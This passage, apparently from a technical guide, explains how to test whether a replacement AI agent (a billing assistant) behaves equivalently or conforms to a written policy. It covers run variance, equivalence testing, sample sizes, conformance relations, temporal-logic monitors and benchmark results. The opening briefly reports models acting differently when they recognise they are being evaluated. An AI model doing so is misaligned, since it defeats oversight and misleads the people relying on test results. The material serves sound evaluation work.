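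The comparison also requires each system to act the same whether or not it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that models took covert actions less often when they were aware of being evaluated. If the new billing assistant recognises tests more often than the old one, the two could act the same in every simulated run but differently with real customers.

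Simulations can contain many clues that they aren't real, such as invented company names or a payment service that always responds instantly. Shadow running removes most of these clues, at least until the first blocked write. After the shadow run, we can give the new assistant a small share of real customers, with a low limit on what it may charge, and check whether its writes follow the same pattern as in the tests.

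## Comparing systems that vary from run to run

An agent can diverge from a recording of its own run, so a difference between one run of the old billing assistant and one run of the new one is weak evidence about the replacement. The company first has to know how much each assistant varies from run to run.

### Why a system differs from itself

Sampling is the most familiar cause of variation between runs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software running the model uses these probabilities to pick one at random. At a lower temperature, the software picks the most likely token more often, and at temperature 0 it always does.

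Batching can change a hosted model's outputs even at temperature 0, because computers round the result of each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different batch size or chip can change the order of the additions inside the model. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can determine which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

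Runs can also differ for reasons outside this computation, such as a search tool returning new results, a slow service timing out, or the provider updating the model without changing its name. Bhardwaj (2026) warns in *AgentAssay* that variation can also be hidden, because some providers store responses to identical requests, so ten repeats may be one response served ten times.

We therefore have to compare distributions. On a given task in a given environment, each system produces each possible trace with some probability, and two systems are equivalent if these probabilities match. We can only estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, so it is natural to compare the difference between two systems with the variation between repeated runs of one system.

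It is easy to forget the yardstick. Suppose the old assistant takes one of two good routes, x or y, with equal probability. Suppose also that a similarity score gives 1 to two runs on the same route and 0.5 to two runs on different routes. The average scores for two possible replacements are:

| The new assistant | Old against old | New against new | Old against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also takes x or y with equal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
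| Always takes x | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both replacements have the same value in the last column, although only the first behaves like the old assistant. We can tell them apart by averaging the two self-comparisons and subtracting the score between the systems, which gives 0 for the first replacement and 0.125 for the second.

### How consistently agents repeat their own calls

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measured how much six models vary when they repeat a task. Each model ran ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or totalling the value of an inventory, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1.

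The first measure, tool sequence similarity (TSS), uses only the names of the tools:

TSS = average over pairs of runs of 1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

Here s and s′ are the sequences of tool names in two runs, |s| is the length of s, and d is the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other, counted as in CORE. Assistant B makes assistant A's three calls and three more, so the similarity of the two sequences is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

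Argument consistency (AC) compares the calls at the same step of two runs:

AC = average over pairs of runs and shared steps of |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|

F and F′ are the sets of argument-value pairs in the two calls. The measure matches calls by position, so one extra read at the start of a run can lower the score for every later step.

Average consistency was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the arguments differently. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for the other tasks. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

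These exact values probably don't apply to current agents. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and there were only three or four tasks of each type.

When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The paper therefore recommends checking the first two calls of each run against a reference trace. But even the tasks it rates as hard took only three calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge. The share could be much smaller in a 50-step run. The check would also miss the double charge in our example, because assistants A and B make the same first two calls.

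The paper's most questionable claim is that differences in tool-call arguments are harmless. The evidence is a weak correlation between argument consistency and correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), whereas tool sequence similarity did predict correctness (r = 0.32). But a correlation that isn't statistically significant can still be real. The reported r and p imply about 75 data points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.35, and that includes the 0.32 found for tool sequences.

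The score also can't separate trivial differences from serious ones. Suppose two runs each send an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. If only the wording of the body differs, the calls share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5. They also score 0.5 if only the recipient differs, although one message has gone to the wrong person. The study's test of correctness fails any run with the wrong email recipient or meeting date.

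### Separating required from optional actions

*When Agents Look the Same* separates required from optional behaviour with a measure called Action Graph Similarity (AGS). For each task, a tool counts as required if every model that succeeded used it, and as optional if only some of them did.

AGS is the average of three scores:

- **Optional tools:** the share of optional tools that both agents use or both skip.
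- **Order of calls:** how similar the agents are in how often they read just before a write, read just after one, and retry a tool after an error.
- **Reuse of results:** how similar they are in how much their calls depend on the results of earlier calls.

Counting required tools as well would have raised the score for optional tools by 12.2 percentage points on average for models from different companies.

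In a controlled test, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 200 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its AGS with Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its AGS with DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A standard graph comparison that doesn't set aside required tools rose for both, by 0.23 and 0.20. This is good evidence that AGS can detect which model's habits another model has picked up, though it comes from one student and one teacher. The score for reuse of results also rose for both, so the opposite changes in AGS came from the other two scores.

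AGS is less suitable for showing that a replacement is safe. It ignores most tool-call arguments, so two assistants can match on every optional tool while one charges the wrong customer. It compares how often agents make calls in particular orders by measuring the angle between their lists of rates, which ignores the size of the rates. An agent that reads before and after one write in ten therefore matches perfectly with an agent that does so for every write. Which tools count as required also depends on the models in the sample, since a tool becomes optional for all of them if one new model succeeds without it.

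### Scoring agents on shared traces

Running every agent many times is expensive. *Agent Behavior Maps* avoids this by collecting a set of reference traces once and measuring how likely each agent would be to take the recorded actions:

1. Give the agent the history up to some step of a reference trace.
2. Compute the logarithm of the probability that it would take the recorded next action.
3. Repeat this for every step of every trace, then subtract the agent's own average from each value.
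4. Define the distance D between two agents as the root mean square difference between their two lists of values.

The goal is to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, between the agents' distributions over whole runs. K is the average, over runs of the first agent, of the logarithm of how much likelier each run is for the first agent than for the second. It is zero if the distributions are the same. The estimate is

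K ≈ (T̄/2) D²

where T̄ is the average length of the reference traces. The paper proves bounds on the error of this estimate under several assumptions:

- After every history that can occur, both agents could take the same actions, and the logarithms of their probabilities for each action differ by at most ε.
- The distribution of reference traces is within λ of each agent's own distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.
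- Runs have a maximum length, T.
- The reference traces are independent samples from one distribution.

The first assumption is strict. If ε is 0.1, no action can be more than about 11% likelier for one agent than for the other. Suppose that, after a missing confirmation, one assistant repeats the charge with probability 0.2% and another with probability 0.1%. This pair violates the assumption because one probability is twice the other. If one assistant sometimes repeats the charge and the other never does, no value of ε is large enough.

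The bounds are also loose. With 500 reference traces and both ε and λ at 0.1, the error at 95% confidence can reach about 0.29Tε², plus a term for differences in the agents' average confidence. Under the same assumptions, K can't exceed 0.5Tε², so the possible error is more than half the largest possible value of K.

The distances rank pairs of agents well. Across the 28 pairs among eight models playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the rank correlation between the distances and the directly measured divergence was 0.95. But the estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5. The paper concludes that a map can show which agents are similar but not how similar they are, so it can't support a claim that two agents differ by less than some limit.

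The map is more useful for choosing which agents to run. In ALFWorld, an agent's actions were more like those of its nearest neighbours on the map than those of agents with similar success rates. But the method needs the probability of a given action, which many commercial services don't reveal, so the study used only models with public weights. It also can't detect differences in how agents act in situations that the reference traces never reach.

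### From single steps to whole runs

A small difference at each step can become a large difference over a run. Suppose that, after every history two agents might share, their distributions over the next action differ by at most e in total variation. Then their distributions over whole runs of T steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T

We can prove this by running the agents side by side:

1. Both agents start with the same task and the same state, so their histories are equal.
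2. If two distributions differ by e in total variation, we can draw one action from each so that the two actions differ with probability exactly e. Each agent on its own still follows its usual probabilities.
3. If the actions are the same, the environment's possible answers have the same probabilities for both agents. We can draw a single answer and give it to both, so their histories remain equal.
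4. At each step, agents that are still together therefore stay together with probability at least 1 − e. After T steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^T.
5. An event such as a double charge can happen in one run and not in the other only if the agents have separated. The probabilities of any event therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^T.

With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Two agents that differ by only 1% at each step could therefore differ by 39 percentage points in how often they ever charge a card twice. Other values are:

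| Difference per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Some pairs of agents reach the bound. If one agent sends an unwanted email with probability 1% at every step and the other never does, the first sends at least one in 39% of 50-step runs. Many pairs will differ by much less than the bound, because their behavior differs only after histories that rarely occur.

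To keep the difference over 50 steps below 2 percentage points, the per-step limit e must be no more than about 0.0004. Restarting a new assistant at each step of some recorded runs can't confirm that the limit holds, because it has to hold after every possible history. For most agents, counting the effects we care about over complete runs is more practical.

### Testing a change of model

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company changes the model behind an agent but keeps its instructions and memories. They call the variation between independent runs of an unchanged agent "replication variance", and count a model change as drift only if it makes a larger difference than this variance.

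Each agent received 96 items based on scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each item, the agent chose among several options, and a follow-up message challenged its choice. Three models each ran every item five times under four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. Two of the conditions were identical, and the difference between their results served as the baseline for the other comparisons.

Before seeing the scenario, every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run. After the challenge, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The comparisons were:

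| Comparison | Difference in compliance (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, repeated | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Gemma, repeated | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, repeated | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Kang and colleagues report significant drift for both pairs that include Gemma, and conclude that switching between GLM and DeepSeek preserves the agent's behaviour. The first finding is reasonable, although the interval for Gemma and DeepSeek only just excludes zero, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

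The conclusion about GLM and DeepSeek is much weaker. The difference of 0.7 points is larger than either model's difference from itself, so the pair passes only because its interval includes zero. That interval also includes 3.5 points, which is more than the measured drift between GLM and Gemma. Two models with similar compliance rates may also break the rules in different scenarios. The study used multiple-choice questions, so it didn't measure how changing the model affects tool calls.

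### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary statistical test assumes that two systems are the same and rejects that assumption only if the data would then be very unlikely. With few runs, it rarely rejects the assumption. Suppose the old assistant makes a mistake in one of 20 runs and the new one in three of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice, gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the difference is far from significant, although the new assistant's observed error rate is three times as high. A company that wants to report "no significant difference" could therefore make that result more likely by running fewer tests.

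To show equivalence, we have to reverse the assumption and make the data rule out a difference that matters. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which drug regulators use to compare generic medicines with the originals:

1. Before running anything, choose a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test the assumption that the new system's rate is higher than the old one's by m or more.
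3. Test the assumption that it is lower by m or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject their assumptions at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. If the true difference is m or more in either direction, the procedure produces a false finding of equivalence at most 5% of the time. With few runs, the interval is too wide to show equivalence, so testing less is no longer an advantage.

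For GLM and DeepSeek, the 90% interval would be roughly −1.5 to 3 points, so the pair fails with a margin of 2 points. The interval is more than 4 points wide, so it wouldn't have fitted between −2 and 2 points even if the measured difference had been zero.

If the company is happy for the new assistant to make fewer mistakes, it needs only the test in step 2. That test is closer to a test of refinement than of equivalence, since it rules out only a change for the worse.

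The company can set a wider margin for differences in greetings than for differences in double charges. It also has to test unauthorised writes separately from success, because models in SABench with nearly equal success rates differed widely in unauthorised writes.

If a comparison tests ten effects and requires all ten to pass, the chance of wrongly declaring the systems equivalent stays below 5%. But if two equivalent systems have an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, they pass all ten only about 11% of the time.

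### How many runs a claim needs

Some effects, such as a double charge, should never happen. If an assistant makes a double charge in 1% of runs, the probability of n runs in a row without one is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when n is 299, so after 299 runs without a double charge, we can exclude a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

| Rate to exclude at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
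|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If both assistants complete 299 clean runs, we can also claim that their rates differ by less than 1 percentage point. A larger difference would put one of the rates above 1%, which the clean runs exclude.

A good assistant can easily fail this test. One that double-charges in 0.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a double charge. If the company decides in advance to allow one double charge, it needs 473 runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

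The runs also have to represent real use. For example, we learn less about how the systems behave on new tasks from running 15 tasks 20 times each than from running 300 different tasks once each.

Now suppose both assistants make some less serious mistake in about 5% of runs, such as sending a badly formatted receipt, and we want to show that the rates are within 2 percentage points. If the true rates are equal, the number of runs needed for each system is approximately

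n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is 0.05 and m is 0.02. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test, and 1.282 allows each of the two tests to fail 10% of the time, so both pass at least 80% of the time. The result is about 2,030 runs per system, or 4,060 in total.

Halving the margin to 1 point multiplies the number of runs needed by four. A small real difference between the systems also makes it much harder to show that they are equivalent. If the true rates are 5% and 6%, the systems are within the 2-point margin, but a test with 2,030 runs of each will show this only about 40% of the time.

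All these calculations assume that runs are independent and that the systems don't change during the test. Stored responses violate the first assumption, and a model update partway through violates the second. Alternating between the two systems helps, because an update that affects both will then affect them at the same point in the test.

### Stopping early

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay is a software library meant to detect regressions, which are changes that make an agent worse, in fewer runs. Its tests can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". For example, a test that requires an agent to succeed at least 85% of the time passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the agent's success rate reaches 85%. An observed success rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200.

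AgentAssay can also use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running total after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an agent with a 90% success rate is acceptable and one with 80% is not. We add the logarithm of how much likelier each result is for the bad agent:

- A success adds log(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12.
- A failure adds log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69.

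With a 5% chance of failing the acceptable agent and a 10% chance of passing the bad one, the agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass. On average the test takes about 54 runs for either agent, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the bad agent, but the formula in the paper yields about 54.)

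In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. The experiments covered four models and three kinds of task, and the test stopped after exactly 22 runs each time because every run passed. Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce any regressions, so the experiments show how soon the test stops when nothing goes wrong but do not show how well it detects a worse agent.

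AgentAssay also converts each trace into a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much it cost. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while comparing success rates had 0%. Without a known change to detect, though, we can't tell how many of these detections were false alarms.

The full system reportedly saves 100% of the cost because it analyses stored traces instead of running the agent. But a new version has no stored traces until someone runs it, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires new runs.

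AgentAssay passes a new version if the drop in success rate from the old version isn't statistically significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of a chosen size. This is better than relying on a lack of significance alone, but it still doesn't show equivalence. Suppose the test has 90% power to detect a 10-point drop, and the observed drop is 5.3 points. The p-value is 0.06, so the new version passes, although the 95% upper limit for the drop is about 11 points. The two one-sided tests procedure with a 10-point margin would not declare the versions equivalent.

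When an effect is rare, a sequential test saves no runs on an assistant that behaves well. Any rule that passes an assistant after fewer than 299 clean runs will pass one with a 1% rate of double charges more than 5% of the time. The test can still save a lot of money on a bad assistant, because it can stop and reject the assistant after a few double charges.

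## Checking tool calls against a written specification

Sometimes a company has no old assistant worth matching, and its standard is a document such as a refund policy or a list of rules. Such a document usually leaves many details open. For example, it may require one charge and one receipt but not specify the receipt's wording or which records the assistant reads first. The assistant doesn't have to do everything the document permits, so the relation to test is refinement, which holds if every possible run of the assistant satisfies the document.

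In the simplest definition, a system refines a specification if every trace of the system is also a trace of the specification. But trace sets include partial traces, so the specification's set contains the trace in which a request has arrived and nothing has happened yet. An assistant that receives requests and never acts produces only traces like this, so it passes even if the specification describes the charge and the receipt in full.

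### Making silence visible

The computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed a relation called *ioco*, for input-output conformance, which treats silence as something a tester can observe. It separates inputs, which the tester provides, from outputs, which the system produces. An agent's outputs are its tool calls and replies, and its inputs are the user's messages and the tools' results. The tester therefore has to simulate both the user and the tools, such as a customer and a payment service.

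A state is quiescent if the system will produce no output there until it gets another input. The symbol δ stands for observing quiescence. *Talking quiescence* (Stokkink, Timmer and Stoelinga, 2012) gives the example of a cash machine that should pay out exactly once, so it must not be quiescent just before paying and must be quiescent just after.

In the notation of Tretmans (2014), a system i conforms to a specification s if

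out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ), for every σ in Straces(s)

Straces(s) contains the specification's sequences of inputs, outputs and observed silences. "i after σ" is the set of states i could be in after σ, and "out" is the set of outputs possible in those states, plus δ if any of them is quiescent.

Suppose the specification for a billing assistant is to charge the card when asked, wait for the confirmation, send one receipt and stop. We leave out the reads, and assume that assistant B charges again if it gets no confirmation within thirty seconds:

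| What has happened | Specification allows | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Charge | Charge | Charge | δ (fails) |
| Request, charge | δ | δ | Charge (fails) | Never gets here |
| Request, charge, confirmation | Receipt | Receipt | Receipt | Never gets here |
| Request, charge, confirmation, receipt | δ | δ | δ | Never gets here |

The idle assistant now fails in the first row, because δ is not among the permitted outputs. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) gives rejecting such trivial systems as a reason for introducing quiescence. But if the document says the assistant "may" charge the card, δ is permitted after a request, and the idle assistant conforms again.

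To catch B, the tester has to withhold the confirmation and wait. No tester can wait forever, so in practice δ means that nothing happened before a time-out. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones et al., 2025) models it this way. A tester that waits only ten seconds will record δ, send the confirmation and pass B.

The definition covers only sequences that appear in the specification. If the payment service returns "card declined" and the specification doesn't cover declined cards, the assistant can do anything afterwards, including charging a different card, and still conform. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to list failures as well as normal sequences.

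Ioco also assumes that the system accepts every input at any time. *Quiescence in Concert* (2026) explains this intuitively: a tester can always provide any input. A harness that rejects messages while a tool is running breaks this assumption. A harness that queues messages satisfies it, but a customer's "stop, don't charge me" may then reach the model after the charge.

Another assumption is that some model of this kind adequately describes the system. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls this the testing hypothesis. Even if it holds, "out" contains everything the agent *might* do, so a second charge in one run proves that B doesn't conform, but a run of A without one is very weak evidence that A does.

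### Messages that arrive out of order

So far the tester has seen every output in the order in which the system produced it. Over a network, this is often false.

*From C to Interaction Trees* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2019) specifies a small networked server as an interaction tree. The server stores one message. When a client sends a new message, the server replies with the stored one and stores the new one in its place. The specification handles one client at a time, but the real server has several connections open, and the network can delay messages on any of them.

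Suppose the server has stored "0". Client 1 sends "a", and a moment later client 2 sends "b":

| Reply to client 1 | Reply to client 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | Correct: "a" arrived first |
| b | 0 | Correct: "b" arrived first |
| 0 | 0 | Wrong: one client must have come second |
| b | a | Wrong: each message would have to arrive before the other |

A tester that assumed the messages arrived in the order they were sent would wrongly reject the second row. It should instead check whether *some* order consistent with the clients' observations satisfies the specification. Koh and colleagues call the corresponding relation network refinement. It requires that any behavior clients can observe from the server through the network is one they could also have observed from the specification through the network.

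The tester can't rearrange events freely, though. If client 1 had received its "0" before client 2 sent anything, the server would already have stored "a", so client 2 would have to receive "a".

When we check an agent against the records of separate services, the order of the records may differ from the order of the agent's requests. For example, if an assistant requests a charge and then a receipt without waiting for the charge to be confirmed, the mail server may record the receipt before the payment service records the charge. A checker that accepts the records in either order will also accept an assistant that made the requests in the wrong order. If the receipt must follow a *confirmed* charge, we can check the harness's trace, which shows whether the confirmation came back before the assistant sent the email.

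### Rules about order in temporal logic

Many documents consist of separate rules instead of a complete description of the job. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, can express such rules as formulas about a trace. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G p means that p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p means that p holds at this step or some later one.
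- X p means that there is a next step and p holds there.
- p W q means that p holds at every step until q does, or to the end if q never does.

Three rules for the billing assistant are then:

| Rule | Formula | Can an unfinished run break it? | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer before charging | ¬charge W lookup | Yes, by charging first | Obeys |
| Never charge twice | G(charge → ¬X F charge) | Yes, by charging again | Breaks it at the third call |
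| After a charge, eventually send a receipt | G(charge → F receipt) | No, the receipt may still come | Obeys |

The formula for double charges requires that no charge is followed by another. A more obvious version, G(charge → X G ¬charge), would fail any run that ends with a charge, because X requires a next step.

The rules about lookups and double charges are safety properties. When a run breaks one, some finite part of the trace shows the violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. The receipt rule is a liveness property. No finite part of an endless run can show that it was broken, because the receipt could still come later. Agents' runs end, so we can check for the receipt then. We could also set a deadline, such as a receipt within three calls of the charge, so that we can detect a violation before the run ends.

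While the agent is working, a monitor can block a second charge before the payment service receives it, but it can only remind the agent about a missing receipt.

An assistant that makes no calls obeys all three rules. Adding the formula F charge excludes this assistant, but that formula should apply only when a charge is due. If Ana has already paid her invoice, the right number of charges is zero.

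### Scoring and blocking with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, extend these formulas to the contents of tool calls. A rule can refer to a call's arguments or result, count calls, or range over values in the trace, as in "every file the agent opens, it eventually closes". A program evaluates the rules without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

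C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If our three rules have equal weights, B scores 0.67, and so does an assistant that charges once but omits the receipt. The software also reports the result for each rule, and these results are more useful than the score for comparing two systems.

The experiments used 12 patterns of work, such as loops and branches, with simple arithmetic tools. Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules for each task from one correct trace and ran seven models under three settings. In the baseline, they scored each run only after it finished. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

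Compliance across the seven models averaged 0.76 in the baseline, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block. Block-and-warn raised compliance in five models, including Gemma-4-31B, which rose from 0.79 to 0.96, and slightly lowered it in two that had started with high scores. Block-and-warn raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points. Ending a run early can also do harm with real tools. If the monitor stops a billing assistant after it charges a customer but before it sends the receipt, the customer is charged without being told.

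Compliance and correctness often did not coincide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of baseline runs but followed the full prescribed sequence of calls in only 15%. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.87 against 0.74, but was right only 43% of the time.

These scores probably overstate how often the models made errors that matter. Every model did worst on call order, but the tools are pure functions, so calling one never changes what another returns. When a task applies the same function to every number in a list, the order of those calls doesn't affect the answer, but the rules still require the order in the correct trace. Treating such calls as independent, as in a Mazurkiewicz trace, would remove these violations.

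Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward. On patterns it had not seen in training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. The rest of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to the correct trace, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the compliance score.

In another experiment, agents answered questions about code, and a rule required every name, path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it always satisfies the rule. When the instructions told Gemma-4-31B to answer from evidence or refuse, the share of its answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and supported, and Elkoussy and Perez attribute most of the larger models' gains to refusals.

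### Contracts with the environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which pairs each rule with an assumption about the environment to form a contract. For example, a contract might assume that the policy service returns a valid refund limit and guarantee that the agent stays within it. If the assumption fails permanently, the contract no longer applies, and ContrAgent's report attributes the problem to the environment rather than to the agent.

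Assumptions in a contract are useful when two assistants ran against services that behaved differently, but they can also keep real errors from counting as violations. For example, if the contract assumes that the payment service never times out, B's second charge after a time-out doesn't count as a violation.

ContrAgent can express order, history and running totals, such as "at most two transfers". It translates each formula into a finite automaton that reads the trace one call at a time. The same automaton can block calls during a run or grade a recorded run.

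Xiao and colleagues tested blocking on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields, some of which the written procedure forbids. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per field:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
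| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the blocking rate fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The completion rate with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor only blocks bad calls and the model still has to produce correct ones.

These results are impressive, but SOPBench suits the method because its procedures are already structured as trees of conditions, which Xiao and colleagues compiled into contracts. A company with a ten-page policy in ordinary prose would first have to turn it into conditions, and could get them wrong. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only 75% of the unsafe traces. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover.

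They also used contracts to grade recorded runs from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, which checks the final database. Claude 3.7 passed 25–60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. It never passed all four without breaking at least one rule, so its combined score for passing and following the rules was zero in every field. In 97–99% of its passing runs, it broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the combined scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Most customers would never notice such a violation, so a single figure for "runs with no violations" is hard to interpret unless we know which rules it includes.

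### Permitted paths as an automaton

Temporal rules allow everything they don't forbid, whereas CORE, the automaton-based framework from Michelakis and colleagues, treats every unlisted call as harmful. A harmful call does not change the automaton's state, so the agent can still continue correctly.

For the billing task, the automaton could allow a lookup, then a charge, then a receipt, with reads of the payment records allowed anywhere. B's second charge and its refund are then harmful. CORE drops the harmless read, which leaves five of B's six calls: lookup, charge, charge, refund and receipt. Its five metrics, worked out from their definitions, are:

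| Metric | How CORE calculates it | Assistant B | Assistant that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path correctness | Similarity to the closest correct path | 0.6 | 0 |
| Path correctness–Kendall's tau composite | Average of path correctness and a score for order | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Prefix criticality | 1 minus the weighted share of harmful calls, with more weight on early ones | 0.81 | 1 |
| Harmful-call rate | Harmful calls divided by the calls that remain | 0.4 | 0 |
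| Efficiency | Length of the correct path divided by all calls made | 0.5 | Undefined |

The order score is (1 + τ)/2, where Kendall's τ is 1 if the matching calls are in the right order and −1 if they are reversed. If fewer than two calls match, CORE sets this score to 0.5, so an agent that does nothing gets 0.25 on the composite.

Prefix criticality is

1 − (Σ mₖβᵏ) / (Σ βᵏ)

where k is the position of a call, counted from 0, and mₖ is 1 if that call is harmful and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, each position has half the weight of the one before it. B's harmful calls are at positions 2 and 3, so it loses 0.375/1.9375, or about 0.19. Early mistakes often do spread, but this weighting is a poor fit for billing, where a double charge costs the customer the same whenever it happens.

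An assistant that does nothing gets a perfect score on both measures of harm. In the experiments, the smallest of the eight models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made the fewest harmful calls per run (0.72) because it often stopped early. We should therefore read the harmful-call rate together with path correctness, which gives no credit for doing nothing.

### Learning the specification from examples

Each CORE task needs its own automaton, which a person has to check. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, instead build a specification from 2 to 10 runs known to be correct:

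1. Record each run as a sequence of states, which in their tests are screenshots.
2. Merge the runs into one graph. Image comparison decides which screenshots show the same state, and a language model judges unclear cases.
3. Keep only the states that every path through the graph to a successful end must visit. Compiler writers call these dominators.
4. Pass a new run if it visits all of these states in order and ends in the right one.

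A loading screen that appears in only some of the examples is optional, while a search dialog that appears in all of them is mandatory.

Sharma and colleagues built a model from three runs of an agent testing an extension for the code editor VS Code. It correctly classified all 25 other runs, of which 11 had passed and 14 had failed. With only 25 runs, the true accuracy could still be as low as about 89%. The product bug was always a missing extension, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would detect subtler faults. The method was worse at explaining failures. It identified the cause in 8 of the 11 runs with the product bug and in 1 of the 3 where the agent had made a mistake.

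The larger risk is that the examples leave out valid paths. Suppose 80% of correct runs open the customer's payment history, although the task doesn't require it. The chance that three independent examples all do so is 0.8³, or 51%. If they do, the learned specification would fail every run that skips this step. With ten examples, the chance is still 11%.

The method can also be too lenient, because it allows extra states anywhere. If we applied it to tool calls and learned the sequence lookup, charge, receipt, B would pass. Its trace contains those calls in the right order, and the method would ignore the second charge and the refund. We need separate rules for what an agent must not do, because examples of correct runs don't show this.

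### Who writes the rules

Elkoussy and Perez could generate rules for their benchmark from correct traces. They expect domain experts to write the rules in real use, but they didn't study what mistakes those experts would make. An agent can also follow a bad procedure perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues use a language model to turn each sentence of a policy into a formula with placeholders. A fixed program then replaces the placeholders with checkable conditions, such as "the refund tool was called". The resulting formula is translated back into ordinary language so that a person can review it. This review should catch formulas that plainly differ from the policy, but it is less likely to catch a missing rule, because the reviewer sees only the rules that exist.

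Some rules also can't be checked from tool calls. The contracts for τ²-bench cover 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and order, and leave out rules that need facts from the database. Such contracts are even less able to check whether a receipt is polite or a refund is reasonable.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to email a receipt after every charge and another forbids all email to customers who have opted out. The assistant can satisfy both rules for an opted-out customer by never charging her, so a program that only checks whether some trace satisfies all the rules will find no conflict. It will find one if we add a requirement to charge her. ContrAgent checks its library for conflicts, but it can only check obligations that someone has written down.

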